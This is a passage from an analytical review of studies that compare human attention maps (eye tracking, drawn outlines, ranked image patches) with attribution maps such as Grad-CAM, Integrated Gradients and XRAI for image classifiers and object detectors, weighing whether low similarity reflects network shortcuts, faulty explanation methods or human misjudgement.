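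If a network recognises pizza by the table, an accurate map of its decision should highlight the table. Carter and colleagues therefore warn against attribution methods that favour areas people find sensible. Low similarity is then the correct result, and a method that raised the similarity would hide the network's reliance on the table.

### Why a strange map is weaker evidence

Arguments for the first reading often start from a map that looks absurd. According to Müller and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2020) found that network maps for skin diseases can highlight body parts such as lips or fingers. Unless such a map accurately shows what the network used, we can't conclude that the network recognises the disease by the body part. An attribution method with a coarse grid could put weight on a lip because a rash is next to it, or it could misplace the weight altogether.

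Even an accurate map would not settle whether the network relies on unsuitable areas, because some skin diseases mostly occur in certain places. Cold sores usually appear around the mouth, so a lip is relevant evidence, though it should not be the only evidence.

To find out, one could cover the lips and see whether the prediction changes, or show the network healthy lips. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that could be tested in a similar way. It had learned to rely on rulers, which were in the pictures because a dermatologist already suspected cancer. One could photograph the same harmless mole with and without a ruler and compare the predictions, without using an attention map.

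### Telling bird species apart

The evidence so far mostly concerns areas outside the object. The main study of the other version of the claim, that networks use the object but miss its most informative part, is *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* by Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021). They recorded the gaze of 25 non-experts on all 11,788 photographs in a collection covering 200 bird species.

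In the task, a person first saw two photographs side by side, one from each of two very similar species such as the barn swallow and the tree swallow, and could study them for as long as they liked. A photograph of one of the two species then appeared for three seconds, and the person had to say which species it showed. The gaze maps come from those three seconds. Five people saw each photograph.

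To check whether people looked at the right places, Rong and colleagues used existing descriptions of each bird's features. From these they calculated which of seven body parts differed most between the two species. In 84.4 percent of the photographs, people had looked longest at that part.

They then compared the gaze maps with maps from a ResNet-50, which classified 85.58 percent of the test photographs correctly. Four attribution methods supplied the network maps, among them Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The comparison used a retraining test called keep-and-retrain:

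1. Reduce every training and test photograph to a segment with the top $p$ percent of its pixels.
2. Train a new ResNet-50 on the training segments, starting from random values.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test segments.
4. Repeat this for nine values of $p$ from 5 to 90, with three training runs for each.

With five kinds of map, this amounts to 135 trained networks. A good map ranks the most informative pixels first, so accuracy should already be high when $p$ is small and rise little after that. The area under the curve of accuracy against $p$ summarizes this in one number.

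The new networks reached 81 percent accuracy when they were given only the top 5 percent of pixels ranked by gaze, and around 70 percent when the pixels were ranked by the network maps. The areas under the curve were much closer, at .716 for gaze, .706 for Grad-CAM and .702 for Integrated Gradients. The human advantage is therefore mainly in the smallest segments. Once a fifth of the photograph is visible, all the maps tend to include the bird's head and wing.

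In one example, people looked at white feathers on a black wing, while the network map highlighted the yellow head. Rong and colleagues conclude that human attention finds more discriminative features. The 81 percent accuracy supports this conclusion as far as the gaze areas are concerned, since a network can only reach it if those areas contain enough information about the species.

The result for the network maps is harder to interpret. The original ResNet-50 may have relied on the yellow head, which would confirm the first reading, or it may have relied on the white feathers while the attribution methods put the weight in the wrong place. The new networks would do worse with the highlighted areas in both cases. The original network never had to classify a segment, and its 85.58 percent accuracy on whole photographs shows that it found useful information in them. Grad-CAM and Integrated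 Gradients explain the same network, so the small difference between their results can only come from the methods.

People also had an easier task. They chose between two species they had just compared, while the network chose among 200, so the best place to look may differ. The position of a gaze segment might give the new network a hint, since people who looked at the throat were probably comparing two species with different throats. Retraining tests in general have this weakness.

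### Training networks on human attention

If networks do worse because they rely on the wrong areas, they should improve when training directs them to the areas people use. Müller and colleagues list several studies that report such improvements. Two of these studies, along with newer work, give enough detail to judge the size of the effect.

Rong and colleagues tried two approaches. In the first, they cut nine crops from the most-viewed areas of each training photograph and added them to the training set under the same species name. The trained network needed only ordinary photographs. The gaze crops raised its accuracy from 85.58 to 88.00 percent, but crops selected with Grad-CAM raised it to 87.68 percent, and crops selected with Integrated Gradients to 87.73 percent. Close-ups of the bird seem to help however they are selected. Gaze added only about 0.3 percentage points more than the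 network's own maps did, or 16 to 19 of the 5,794 test photographs. The comparison included no randomly selected crops, so even the gain from the network's maps may not depend on the maps being accurate.

The second approach gave the network the gaze map as an extra input. One half of the network received the photograph, and the other half received a copy with the areas people had looked at brightened. Gaze made more of a difference here. Accuracy rose to 86.99 percent with gaze, compared with 85.66 with Integrated Gradients and 85.04 with Grad-CAM, which is below the original network's accuracy. On 1,083 chest X-rays with gaze from one radiologist, the same approach raised accuracy from 70.97 to 74.42 percent, while adding crops raised it only to 71.86.

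However, this network needs a person's gaze data for every new picture. A radiologist who lingers on a shadow in the left lung has already done part of the diagnosis, and the gaze map gives the network the result. The improvement shows that gaze contains useful information, but it doesn't show that the original network used unsuitable areas.

One failure that Rong and colleagues describe suggests that the image areas people look at can also mislead a network. After training on gaze crops, their network misclassified a Caspian tern as an elegant tern because it relied on the feet instead of the beak. People had also looked at the feet, because foot colour helps to distinguish a Caspian tern from a common tern, but it didn't help with the elegant tern.

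Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, measured accuracy and similarity in the same experiment. They used 1,882 photographs of 60 bird species and cropped them to the bird, which removed most of the background. Each of three networks received an added component that weights image areas. In one version, the component learned its weights freely. In another, training also pushed the weights towards human gaze. The table gives the result for the free version first and for the gaze-trained version second:

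| Network | Accuracy | Information gain | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | .235 / .247 | .386 / .456 | .671 / .678 |
| VGG | .423 / .430 | .612 / .703 | .687 / .674 |
| ResNet | .550 / .553 | .157 / .690 | .666 / .654 |

The last two columns are similarity scores designed to discount people's tendency to look at the centre. Information gain measures how much better a map predicts fixations than a baseline map does. Shuffled AUC is the probability that the map gives more weight to a place where people looked in this picture than to one where they looked in another picture, so a score of .5 is chance level.

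The ResNet's map became far more human-like by information gain, but the network classified only three more of the 982 test photographs correctly, which could easily be chance. Its map became slightly less human-like by shuffled AUC, as did VGG's. The ResNet results hardly support Lai and colleagues' conclusion that networks classify birds better the closer their attention is to people's.

They also replaced the learned weights with the actual gaze map, which is as close to human attention as such a component can get. The ResNet then reached .556, getting six more photographs right than with freely learned weights. VGG gained more, rising from .423 to .448. The networks had limited room to improve because only the weighting component and the final layers could adapt during training.

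A more recent experiment used a vision transformer. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, took a model that Google had trained to classify ImageNet photographs and adjusted only the parts that compute attention weights. The training pursued two goals at once:

$$L = L_{\text{distill}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term penalises any change in the final internal representation, from which the model computes the class. The second term penalises differences between the transformer's attention map and a map of where people looked, recorded with mouse clicks instead of an eye tracker. As a control, Knights trained another copy of the transformer on the same human maps but paired each map with the wrong photograph.

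The properly trained copy became more similar to people than both the original and the control on all five similarity scores, but the changes were modest. For instance, its attention became more concentrated, but this closed only about a tenth of the gap to human maps. Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, damaged photographs, and ObjectNet, a test that shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The statistical evidence for no difference was strong in all three cases.

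Knights describes this as human-like attention without a loss in performance, but the training was partly set up to produce that result. It kept the last layer fixed and let the final representation change very little, so accuracy could hardly change either. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a transformer that was free to change its decisions would benefit from using the image areas people attend to. It does show that an attention map can become more human-like while performance stays the same, even on photographs with unfamiliar surroundings, where giving up a shortcut should have helped.

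Knights repeated the procedure with a ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3 to 68.7 percent, and the correlation with human maps fell from .39 to .11. Since the training made the maps less human-like, the loss of accuracy is not evidence that the areas humans attend to are bad for the network.

Fel and colleagues (2022) reported that more accurate networks tended to have less human-like maps. This trend counts against the claim that low similarity reflects a poor choice of areas, because a poor choice should lead to more mistakes. But the first reading could still be right, since a shortcut improves accuracy as long as the test photographs contain it. Settling this would require comparing similarity with accuracy on photographs where the usual surroundings are missing.

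## The second reading: the explanation method misreports what the network used

Suppose a network recognises lighthouses by the lamp room, much as people do, but its attribution map highlights the base of the tower. The similarity score would be low because of an error in the attribution method, and a more accurate method would produce a map closer to the human one.

Testing for this requires measuring fidelity, which is how accurately a network map shows what the network used. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, a map with high fidelity highlights the snow, whether or not people look there. Stefani and colleagues instead use "fidelity" to mean a map's similarity to human gaze, which they treat as the ground truth. By their measure, an accurate map of the husky network would score badly if people looked at the dog.

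### How errors arise inside the methods

Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each feature map over the whole grid, which discards information about where the feature mattered. Suppose a feature map has two cells, each with a value of 1, and the score depends only on the first cell, with gradients of 4 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients and gives both cells a weight of 2. Multiplying each value by its own gradient would have given 4 and 0.

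How much harm this does depends on what follows the last convolutional layer. A ResNet averages each feature map over the grid and then computes the class score as a weighted sum:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

The weights $w_k^c$ and the constant $b^c$ come from training. The gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Before the ReLU step, Grad-CAM's values for all cells add up to exactly $y^c - b^c$, so the method divides the score correctly among the cells. But in an object detector, which marks each object in a picture with a box and a class, the gradients are concentrated around the object in question, and averaging them spreads the weight to other places.

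Even when Grad-CAM divides a ResNet's score correctly among cells, it can assign the score to the wrong areas of the image. As Müller and colleagues explain, Grad-CAM is based on the assumption that a cell's activation shows where the feature is in the photograph. But every convolutional layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so after about 150 layers a cell can contain information from far outside the square it covers on the map. A cell over the lower part of a lighthouse could have a high value because of the lamp room above. This would produce the pattern in the lighthouse maps, but the study did not test whether it happened.

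Enlarging the grid adds a further error of position, because smooth interpolation between its few cells creates detail that the network map never had. The grid may have been coarser than 14 by 14 cells. A standard ResNet reduces the width of an image by a factor of 32, so a 224-pixel input leaves only 7 by 7 cells. A 5 percent segment would then cover about two and a half cells instead of about ten.

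Dropping negative values also makes dark areas ambiguous. For instance, Grad-CAM hardly ever highlighted the faces of people in offices. The network may not have used people, or a person may have counted against "office" because people are more common in photographs of other places.

Integrated Gradients has a different weakness, which is that its results depend on the baseline. Consider a network whose score is $wx$, where $w$ is a weight and $x$ is the brightness of a single pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The gradient is $w$ along the whole path from the baseline brightness $x'$ to $x$, so the pixel's credit is $w(x - x')$. If $w$ is 1, a light grey pixel with a brightness of 0.9 gets 0.9 with a black baseline and −0.1 with a white one. Both results satisfy completeness, since each equals the change in output from its baseline. They measure the pixel's contribution relative to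 different colours, and it is not obvious which result a human map should resemble.

XRAI uses both baselines, but this doesn't entirely solve the problem. In the same example, a medium grey pixel of 0.5 gets $0.5w$ from one run and $-0.5w$ from the other, which cancel out however large $w$ is. XRAI also averages credit within each image region, so its map follows the regions' borders. If a plain white tower forms one region and only its top tenth earned any credit, the whole tower appears in the map with a tenth of that value. Using overlapping regions of different sizes helps only where the photograph has a visible edge between the top and the rest. Müller and colleagues noticed that in images of offices and dining rooms, XRAI tended to select uniform areas with clear edges, such as chair seats and dark computer screens.

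An attribution map can even be blank for an object that the network has detected. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this happening in the detector YOLOv5s in *Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data*. YOLOv5s has separate outputs for small, medium and large objects, and the output for small objects branches off before the last few layers. Those layers can't influence the small-object output, so their gradients are zero and a map taken from the last layer is blank.

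### One network, several maps

Two accurate attribution methods should broadly agree when applied to the same decision. In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) applied Grad-CAM and XRAI to two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They used 100 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, for which an earlier study had collected human maps.

They scored the overlap by intersection over union, which divides the area that two masks share by the area that they cover together. It is always lower than the Dice score unless the masks are identical or don't touch. A value of .264, for example, corresponds to a Dice score of about .42. These are the averages:

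| Network | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | .216 | .197 |
| EfficientNet B6 (convolutional) | .189 | .221 |
| Swin (transformer) | .264 | .079 |
| CaiT (transformer) | .101 | .082 |

Swin is the most human-like of the four networks according to Grad-CAM and the least human-like according to XRAI, where it is nearly level with CaiT. Both methods were applied to the same photographs, human maps and network decisions, so the threefold difference can only come from the methods themselves. A study that used only one of them could have reached the wrong conclusion about Swin.

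Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are closer to people than transformers are when measured with XRAI, and that transformers are closer when measured with Grad-CAM. The XRAI claim fits their numbers, but the Grad-CAM claim holds only for Swin. CaiT has the lowest Grad-CAM score of all the networks, and the two transformers together average .18, compared with .20 for the convolutional networks. Müller and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Grad-CAM maps of convolutional networks are closer to people's attention maps than XRAI maps are, but this holds for the ResNet but not the EfficientNet.

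The human maps in this comparison were also limited to the object itself because, according to Müller and colleagues, people in the study that produced them could select only parts of the object. A network map that correctly showed the network's use of the surroundings would have received a lower similarity score for it.

The measures come from *Shared Interest* (2021), by Boggust and colleagues. It also defines saliency coverage, the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the human area. Morrison and colleagues quote its interpretation that a high value means the model "relies almost exclusively on ground truth features". This follows only if the model relied on the highlighted area. For Swin, saliency coverage was .51 with Grad-CAM and .26 with XRAI, so at least one of these values misstates how much the model relied on the object.

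Similarity also depends on which layer the map comes from. In the study of YOLOv5s, 59 people searched photographs for objects of a given class. Maps from the detector's early layers had an average correlation of .30 with their gaze, and maps from its later layers reached .36. When another 59 people just looked at the pictures and rated how much they liked them, the early layers had a slightly higher correlation than the later ones, .21 against .19. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of what each part of the network does. They may be right, but the results also mean that no single number describes how similar this network is to people.

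### Testing maps against the network

An early test of fidelity checked whether a map depends at all on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards layer by layer. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains its decision should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every step on the way back, hardly changed.

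This matters for comparisons with people because guided backpropagation can produce very human-like maps. *Passive attention in artificial neural networks predicts human visual selectivity* (Langlois et al., 2021) drew on 79 experiments in which 7,810 participants performed six kinds of task, such as locating objects or viewing pictures freely. Guided backpropagation, applied to fairly simple networks, best predicted what people's results in these tasks had in common. Its maps seem to pick out edges and other conspicuous structure, which also attracts people's attention. The method that best matched people therefore produces maps that barely depend on the upper layers, where the network reaches its decision.

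Passing the randomisation test proves less than failing it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that uninformative, noise-like maps easily get high scores because they change whenever the network does. They also found that features with strong activations tend to keep influencing the output after the layers above them are randomised, so even an accurate map should change only partly.

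*CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022) takes another approach, using pictures for which the correct map is known. The pictures are computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A network answers questions such as what colour the small cube is, and if it answers correctly, it presumably used the cube. Researchers can then measure how much of a map's weight falls on the cube, without asking anyone where they would look. The benchmark compares ten attribution methods, some of which did better or worse than earlier tests had suggested. But a method that works on coloured solids may fail on a photograph of a dining room, where no single object determines the answer.

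*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that satisfy completeness and a further condition called linearity, among them Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It proves that for reasonably flexible models, such methods can do no better than guessing at some simple questions, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature changed. Completeness therefore can't guarantee that Integrated Gradients is right about a particular lighthouse, though the proof doesn't show that it is wrong.

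For ordinary photographs, researchers usually test a map by changing the picture and observing the network. In a deletion test, they remove the most heavily weighted areas first and record how far the network's confidence drops. In an insertion test, they start with an empty image, add those areas first, and record how far confidence rises. The score for each test is the area under the confidence curve. If the map is accurate, confidence should change early. However, partly hidden pictures are unlike anything the network was trained on, and this also affects the scores. Müller and colleagues cite several studies that cast doubt on the reliability and validity of fidelity metrics in general.

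### Object detectors and human gaze

Deletion and insertion need only a ranking of image areas, and the ranking doesn't have to come from the network. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used both measures to evaluate human gaze maps as if they were explanations of a network.

The researchers trained two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, on 69,400 photographs of traffic. Each found about three quarters of the objects in new photographs. For the comparison, the researchers selected two sets of 160 photographs and tracked the eyes of 49 people viewing the first set and 27 viewing the second. People searched each picture for cars, trucks and buses, pressed a key when they thought they had found them all, and then clicked where they remembered seeing them. Each picture's gaze map contains the fixations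 of everyone who saw it, blurred by about one degree of visual angle.

Each test had 100 steps. The deletion test replaced the removed areas with random colours, and the insertion test revealed areas on a black background. For the detectors, the total area was limited to the combined size of the boxes the network drew.

The attribution maps came from Grad-CAM, a variant called Grad-CAM++, and two new methods, FullGrad-CAM and FullGrad-CAM++. The new methods skip the averaging and multiply each value by its own gradient:

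$$S = \sum_m \mu\left(\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\right)\right)$$

Here $y^m$ is the score of detected object $m$, $\odot$ is cell-by-cell multiplication, and $\mu$ rescales each object's map to values between 0 and 1 before the maps are added. FullGrad-CAM++ also sets negative gradients to zero.

In the insertion test, human gaze maps had higher fidelity than the attribution maps in most cases. The deletion test gave a similar result for YOLOv5s, but for Faster R-CNN the two new methods did better than gaze. Liu and colleagues distrust the Faster R-CNN result because the network's maps consist of scattered fragments in a grid-like pattern, which can distort the deletion score.

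The participants knew nothing about the detectors, so their gaze maps cannot have been designed to explain them. If these maps are still better than the attribution maps at predicting which areas a detector needs, the attribution maps must have left out or underrated some of those areas. This is the most direct evidence for the second reading. Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors may use similar information, which current attribution methods don't capture well.

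However, gaze maps may score well on the insertion test because of their shape as well as their location. They consist of smooth, connected blobs on vehicles. A detector can hardly recognise a car from scattered fragments on a black background. A useful control would be an equally smooth blob in the middle of each box, which involves no human attention.

### Why the result does not carry over to classifiers

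In their study of image classifiers, Müller and colleagues cite the finding about gaze as a result about deep networks in general. The earlier conference paper they cite, *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection* (2023), covered only detectors. The longer study by Liu and colleagues added two classifiers and found the opposite result.

The classifiers were ResNet-50, which named 91 percent of 144 ImageNet photographs correctly, and Xception, which named 89 percent. The photographs came from 18 everyday classes, such as lion, lemon, harp and umbrella. The gaze data came from two tasks. In one, people named the object aloud as quickly as possible. In the other, they saw the object's name and typed an explanation of why the picture showed that object, as if for a young child.

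The gaze maps from both quick naming and explanation had lower fidelity than the maps from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Liu and colleagues infer that people and classifiers use different features, which supports the first reading rather than the second. But the gaze maps from the explanation task had higher fidelity than those from quick naming and were more similar to the network maps. People may look at very little of a lion when naming it quickly, but they look at everything they mention when explaining it. Part of the gap between human and network maps therefore comes from the task people were given.

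Detectors and classifiers differ for good reasons. A detector has to draw a box around the car, so its decision depends on the car's outline, whereas a classifier can identify a harp from the concert hall behind it. Grad-CAM also suits the two classifiers better, because both average the last grid before computing the class scores, so the method's own averaging does no harm. The lighthouse study used a similar classifier, so for that study the detector result shows at most that attribution methods can fail.

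The classifier result doesn't prove that Grad-CAM is accurate either. It shows only that Grad-CAM ranks the areas better than gaze does, and both rankings could be very inaccurate.

### Training a method to resemble people

If attribution methods miss what detectors use and human gaze captures some of it, gaze might help improve the methods. Liu and colleagues tried this with HAG-XAI (Human Attention-Guided XAI). It changes how the attribution method combines activations and gradients into a map, but not the network or its decisions. Four of its eight adjustable numbers set how much positive and negative activations and gradients count, and the other four control two blurring steps, one for the gradients and one for the finished map. For detectors, HAG-XAI also rescales each object's map by the object's area, because people tend to look at small objects more than at large ones. Training adjusts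 the eight numbers to make the maps resemble human gaze as closely as possible.

For the detectors, the correlation with gaze rose above .7 on photographs not used in training. Fidelity improved as well, except for Faster R-CNN in the deletion test. The trained method also did better on 5,000 everyday photographs from another collection, for which it had no gaze data. Its insertion score there was .133, compared with .109 for Grad-CAM and .004 for FullGrad-CAM, and its deletion score was .756, compared with .741 and .521. (Higher is better in both tests, because Liu and colleagues count the drop in confidence.)

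These gains support the second reading in a way that the gaze maps alone do not. HAG-XAI uses the same activations and gradients as FullGrad-CAM, so the information about what the detector used was already in them, and the standard formula lost some of it. The training also turned negative values positive, which suggests that the parts Grad-CAM throws away contain useful information.

However, most of the improvement came from blurring. Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time:

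| Detector and version | Correlation with gaze | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, no added parts | .36 | .010 | .448 |
| YOLOv5s, blurring only | .67 | .081 | .561 |
| YOLOv5s, everything except blurring | −.32 | .000 | .533 |
| YOLOv5s, complete method | .69 | .084 | .566 |
| Faster R-CNN, no added parts | .54 | .056 | .776 |
| Faster R-CNN, blurring only | .64 | .132 | .669 |
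| Faster R-CNN, complete method | .72 | .129 | .670 |

For YOLOv5s, blurring alone accounts for more than nine tenths of the gain on all three measures, which fits the suspicion that the insertion test gives higher scores to connected areas. The version without blurring produces maps that are somewhat opposite to human gaze and completely fail the insertion test, yet its deletion score is better than that of the unmodified method. The deletion score is therefore weak evidence of fidelity here, because it favours such maps.

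With Faster R-CNN, going from blurring alone to the complete method raised the correlation with gaze from .64 to .72, while the insertion score, a measure of fidelity, fell slightly.

The classifiers show this more generally. HAG-XAI raised the correlation with human gaze for both networks and both human tasks, to more than .7 with gaze from the explanation task. Fidelity fell slightly on every measure except Xception's insertion score. The networks had not changed, so their maps became more human-like but, if anything, less accurate. A researcher who chose attribution methods by their similarity to human gaze would have picked the less faithful one.

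Similarity is a poor guide to fidelity even for single photographs. Liu and colleagues correlated similarity with fidelity across photographs for the FullGrad-CAM methods. With the insertion test, the correlation was .18 for YOLOv5s and .09 for Faster R-CNN, so differences in similarity account for at most about 3 percent of the variation in fidelity. With the deletion test, both correlations were slightly negative and not significantly different from zero.

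## The third reading: people are wrong about which areas matter

In the explanations so far, the human map is correct and the fault lies in the network or the attribution method. But the human map can also be wrong, in three ways. First, the recording can miss what the person used. Someone looking at a boat may recognise a lighthouse by its outline against the sky, but the gaze map will mark the boat. Second, people can misjudge their own perception. The same person may later mark the lamp room as the decisive part, although they used the outline. Third, someone may really rely on the lamp room when the shape of the whole tower would be a more reliable clue.

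People use the wrong areas to recognise something only in the last case. Someone who recognises lighthouses perfectly well can still produce a misjudged drawing, and a poor recording is no evidence about people's abilities. Most of the evidence for the third reading concerns poor recordings and misjudgements.

### What gaze maps leave out and what they add

Psychologists use the term "gist" for the overall meaning of a scene that people take in at a glance, before their eyes move. According to research reviewed by Müller and colleagues, gist comes partly from objects that help identify the scene, such as a computer screen in an office, and partly from patterns of structure and colour across the whole picture. These patterns make a scene look open or closed, hot or cold, still or in motion. People confuse deserts with waterfalls less often than with wheat fields, because deserts and waterfalls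 differ in all these respects.

A fixation can't mark a pattern that covers the whole picture. People also rarely look at uniform areas such as sand or sky. The gaze map of a desert may therefore show the horizon and a few objects but leave out most of the sand, even if the sand made the scene recognisable.

Gaze maps also include fixations that had nothing to do with recognising the scene. In the lighthouse study, people took 2.1 seconds on average to press a key, although they can grasp the gist of a scene in an instant. They probably spent some of the remaining time remembering which of the six keys stood for "windmill", while the eye tracker kept recording. Müller and colleagues foresaw this problem and hoped that people would at least look at the relevant area while they chose a key.

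Other fixations come from searching the places where an object is likely to be. People expect aeroplanes in the sky and pedestrians on the ground, and someone looking for a laptop may look at the table first.

People tend to look at the centre of an image even when the relevant content is elsewhere, as happened with the landscapes in the lighthouse study. Faces attract the eyes by reflex, and strong colours and contrasts can too. Psychologists still debate how much contrast matters in itself, because conspicuous things are usually also meaningful.

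It can be hard to tell whether such a glance is a distraction. People always looked at the person in an office photograph, but they also included the person when they drew around the relevant area. Drawing is deliberate, so they apparently thought someone sitting at a desk helps to identify an office.

### What people leave out when they choose deliberately

Asking people to draw around the areas they used avoids recording stray glances, but it requires them to know which areas those were. People usually recognize things too quickly to notice how they do it, so they may instead work out what defines a lighthouse and outline that. They then leave out the coast, even if it helped them recognize the lighthouse.

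The drawings in the lighthouse study fit this account. For lighthouses and windmills, people included little of the surroundings, and some traced the individual blades of a windmill. For offices, some people outlined a single object such as a computer screen, others the desk area, and others almost the entire room. Unless these people recognised offices in very different ways, some of them must have been wrong about which areas they needed.

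But a drawing without the coast is not necessarily wrong, because a lighthouse in full view may be recognisable without its surroundings. To show that people leave out something important, researchers have to test whether the areas people choose are less useful than other areas.

### A guessing game with 50 patches

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test with 300 ImageNet photographs, six from each of 50 classes. They used only photographs that all three networks in their study had classified correctly. This may have favoured the networks, because it excluded pictures in which they had relied on misleading areas.

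Each photograph had 50 patches. For each one, five of 68 online workers selected and ranked patches for the named object. The instructions encouraged them to include patches that showed useful context, and they selected 17 or 18 patches on average.

Workers largely agreed with each other. Their lists had a rank-biased overlap of .7, a score that gives most weight to the top of each list and is 1 for identical lists. Zhang and colleagues merged the five lists for each photograph into a single order, then appended the patches nobody selected, in random order. For the networks, they ranked the same patches by SHAP score.

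Another 309 workers played a guessing game. Each worker saw patches in only one of the four orders, either the human order or one of the networks' orders. They started with one visible patch and could reveal more, one at a time, with up to three guesses after each. After 25 patches, the whole picture appeared for a final round of guesses. Among the five workers who saw a picture in the same order, whoever named the object from the fewest patches earned a three-cent bonus.

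The table shows how many of the 300 pictures workers recognised and how many patches they needed on average. The easy and difficult groups reflect how hard the workers found the pictures.

| Order of patches | Recognised within 5 patches | Recognised in total | Patches needed, easy | Patches needed, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33 | 217 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 62 | 222 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
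| Inception-V3 | 21 | 236 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| VGG19 | 16 | 244 | 13.1 | 15.8 |

With the order from Inception-ResNet-V2, workers recognised almost twice as many pictures within five patches as with the human order. The average difference was much smaller, at about one patch for easy pictures and a third of a patch for difficult ones. (The paper reports the difference for easy pictures as statistically significant, but its degrees of freedom fit a comparison of three orders, not four.)

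The other two networks did worse than people at the start of the game. Zhang and colleagues also compared the orders in pairs, counting the pictures on which each order needed fewer patches than the other. Inception-ResNet-V2's order beat the human order on 130 pictures and lost on 98. If the two orders were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. The human order beat Inception-V3's by 126 pictures to 112 and VGG19's by 127 to 114, but chance could easily explain either margin.

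The human order led to the fewest recognised pictures in total, while VGG19's led to the most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that VGG19's total was highest because SHAP gave scores to nearly all of its patches. SHAP scored fewer patches for the other two networks, so their orders became random at some point. The human order also became random at some point.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people are not always better than networks at selecting informative patches, and their results support this. In a later study, Müller and colleagues summarise the finding more broadly. They say it shows that people classify images better from areas selected by an attribution method than from areas selected by other people. When measured by the number of patches needed, this is true for only one of the three networks.

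### Whether context explains the result

In the pictures for which Inception-ResNet-V2 did much better than people, Zhang and colleagues found that people had concentrated on the object, while the network had also selected parts of the surroundings. For a photograph of women in kimonos, people's most useful patches showed the garments, while the network's also showed faces and hands. Those make "kimono" easier to guess because they show that a person is wearing the cloth.

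Context can't be the whole explanation, though. According to Zhang and colleagues, VGG19 tended to select context first, but workers needed more patches with its order than with any other. For a picture of a boathouse, the human order worked better because people had mostly selected the boathouse, while the networks had selected sky, river and grass.

Similarity to people's choices doesn't explain the result either. For easy pictures, 87 percent of Inception-ResNet-V2's top five patches and 89 percent of Inception-V3's matched people's choices. But workers recognised 62 pictures within five patches with Inception-ResNet-V2's order and only 21 with Inception-V3's. A few well-chosen patches seem to account for most of the difference.

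One likely problem with the human order is that people judged how relevant each patch was, while the guessing game depended on what the patches showed together. Five patches of the same silk may all be highly relevant to "kimono", but those after the first add little. A less relevant patch that shows a hand may help more.

### Whether the task or the people are at fault

Müller and colleagues object that the task leads people to select all of the object's patches first, which may not reflect how they recognise the object. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that people may use more context than they realise.

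The task's details support this objection. The workers who selected patches already knew the name of the object, and nobody told them that others would have to guess it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately withheld this information because the networks had not learned to help people guess either. They acknowledge that different instructions might have led to different choices. In the study by Das and colleagues, people had to sharpen areas of a picture so that someone else could answer a question, and those areas were almost as useful as the full picture.

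The workers were encouraged to include context, and with 17 or 18 selections they had room for it, but context selected late was of little use in the game. Players who saw the patches in the human order needed only about ten on average to recognise an easy picture. If a worker selected twelve patches of kimono and then a face, the face usually came too late to help.

The game also changed which areas were worth selecting. Someone who sees a whole kimono may not need the face, but someone who sees only a patch of dark silk could mistake it for a curtain. People who chose the silk may have correctly identified what they used in the full picture, even though it was a poor clue in the game.

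However, the ready-made patches can't be the only cause. In the lighthouse study, people could draw any outline they liked, and they still left out most of the surroundings of lighthouses and windmills. More generally, people seem to mark the object because they are asked which area is relevant to a named class.

In their later study, Müller and colleagues expected human segments to be easier to classify than network segments because, they write, both the gaze maps and the drawings included ample context. This description fits the offices and landscapes better than the lighthouses. New viewers did classify human segments more accurately overall, the opposite of what one would expect from the usual summary of Zhang's experiment.

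It is still uncertain whether people use inferior clues. Zhang and colleagues recorded what people selected when they already knew the answer, not what they used to recognise the object. Rong and colleagues' study of bird species comes closer to testing this. Its result favours people, although comparing the two species beforehand may have prepared them unusually well.

### Looking, naming and explaining

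If the task partly determines which areas people mark, the same person should produce different maps for different tasks, even when only gaze is recorded. Yang, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *HSI* (2022) with 20 people and 160 photographs from 20 classes, such as zebra, pizza and umbrella. In one session, people simply looked at each photograph for five seconds. In a later session, they saw it again with its class name and typed why the name fitted.

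The researchers described each person's gaze with a hidden Markov model, which identifies the areas a person looked at and the probability of moving from one to another. They then sorted the gaze patterns into "explorative" ones, which cover large areas, and "focused" ones, which concentrate on a few details. Gaze was clearly more focused when people explained the class than when they looked freely. Everyone did the free viewing first, so familiarity with the pictures may account for some of the difference.

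Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, instead compared explaining with naming. Sixty-two people named the object in each of the 160 photographs aloud, as quickly as they could, and later explained their classifications in writing. Each picture appeared only after they had looked at a cross in the corner of the screen, so their gaze did not start at its centre.

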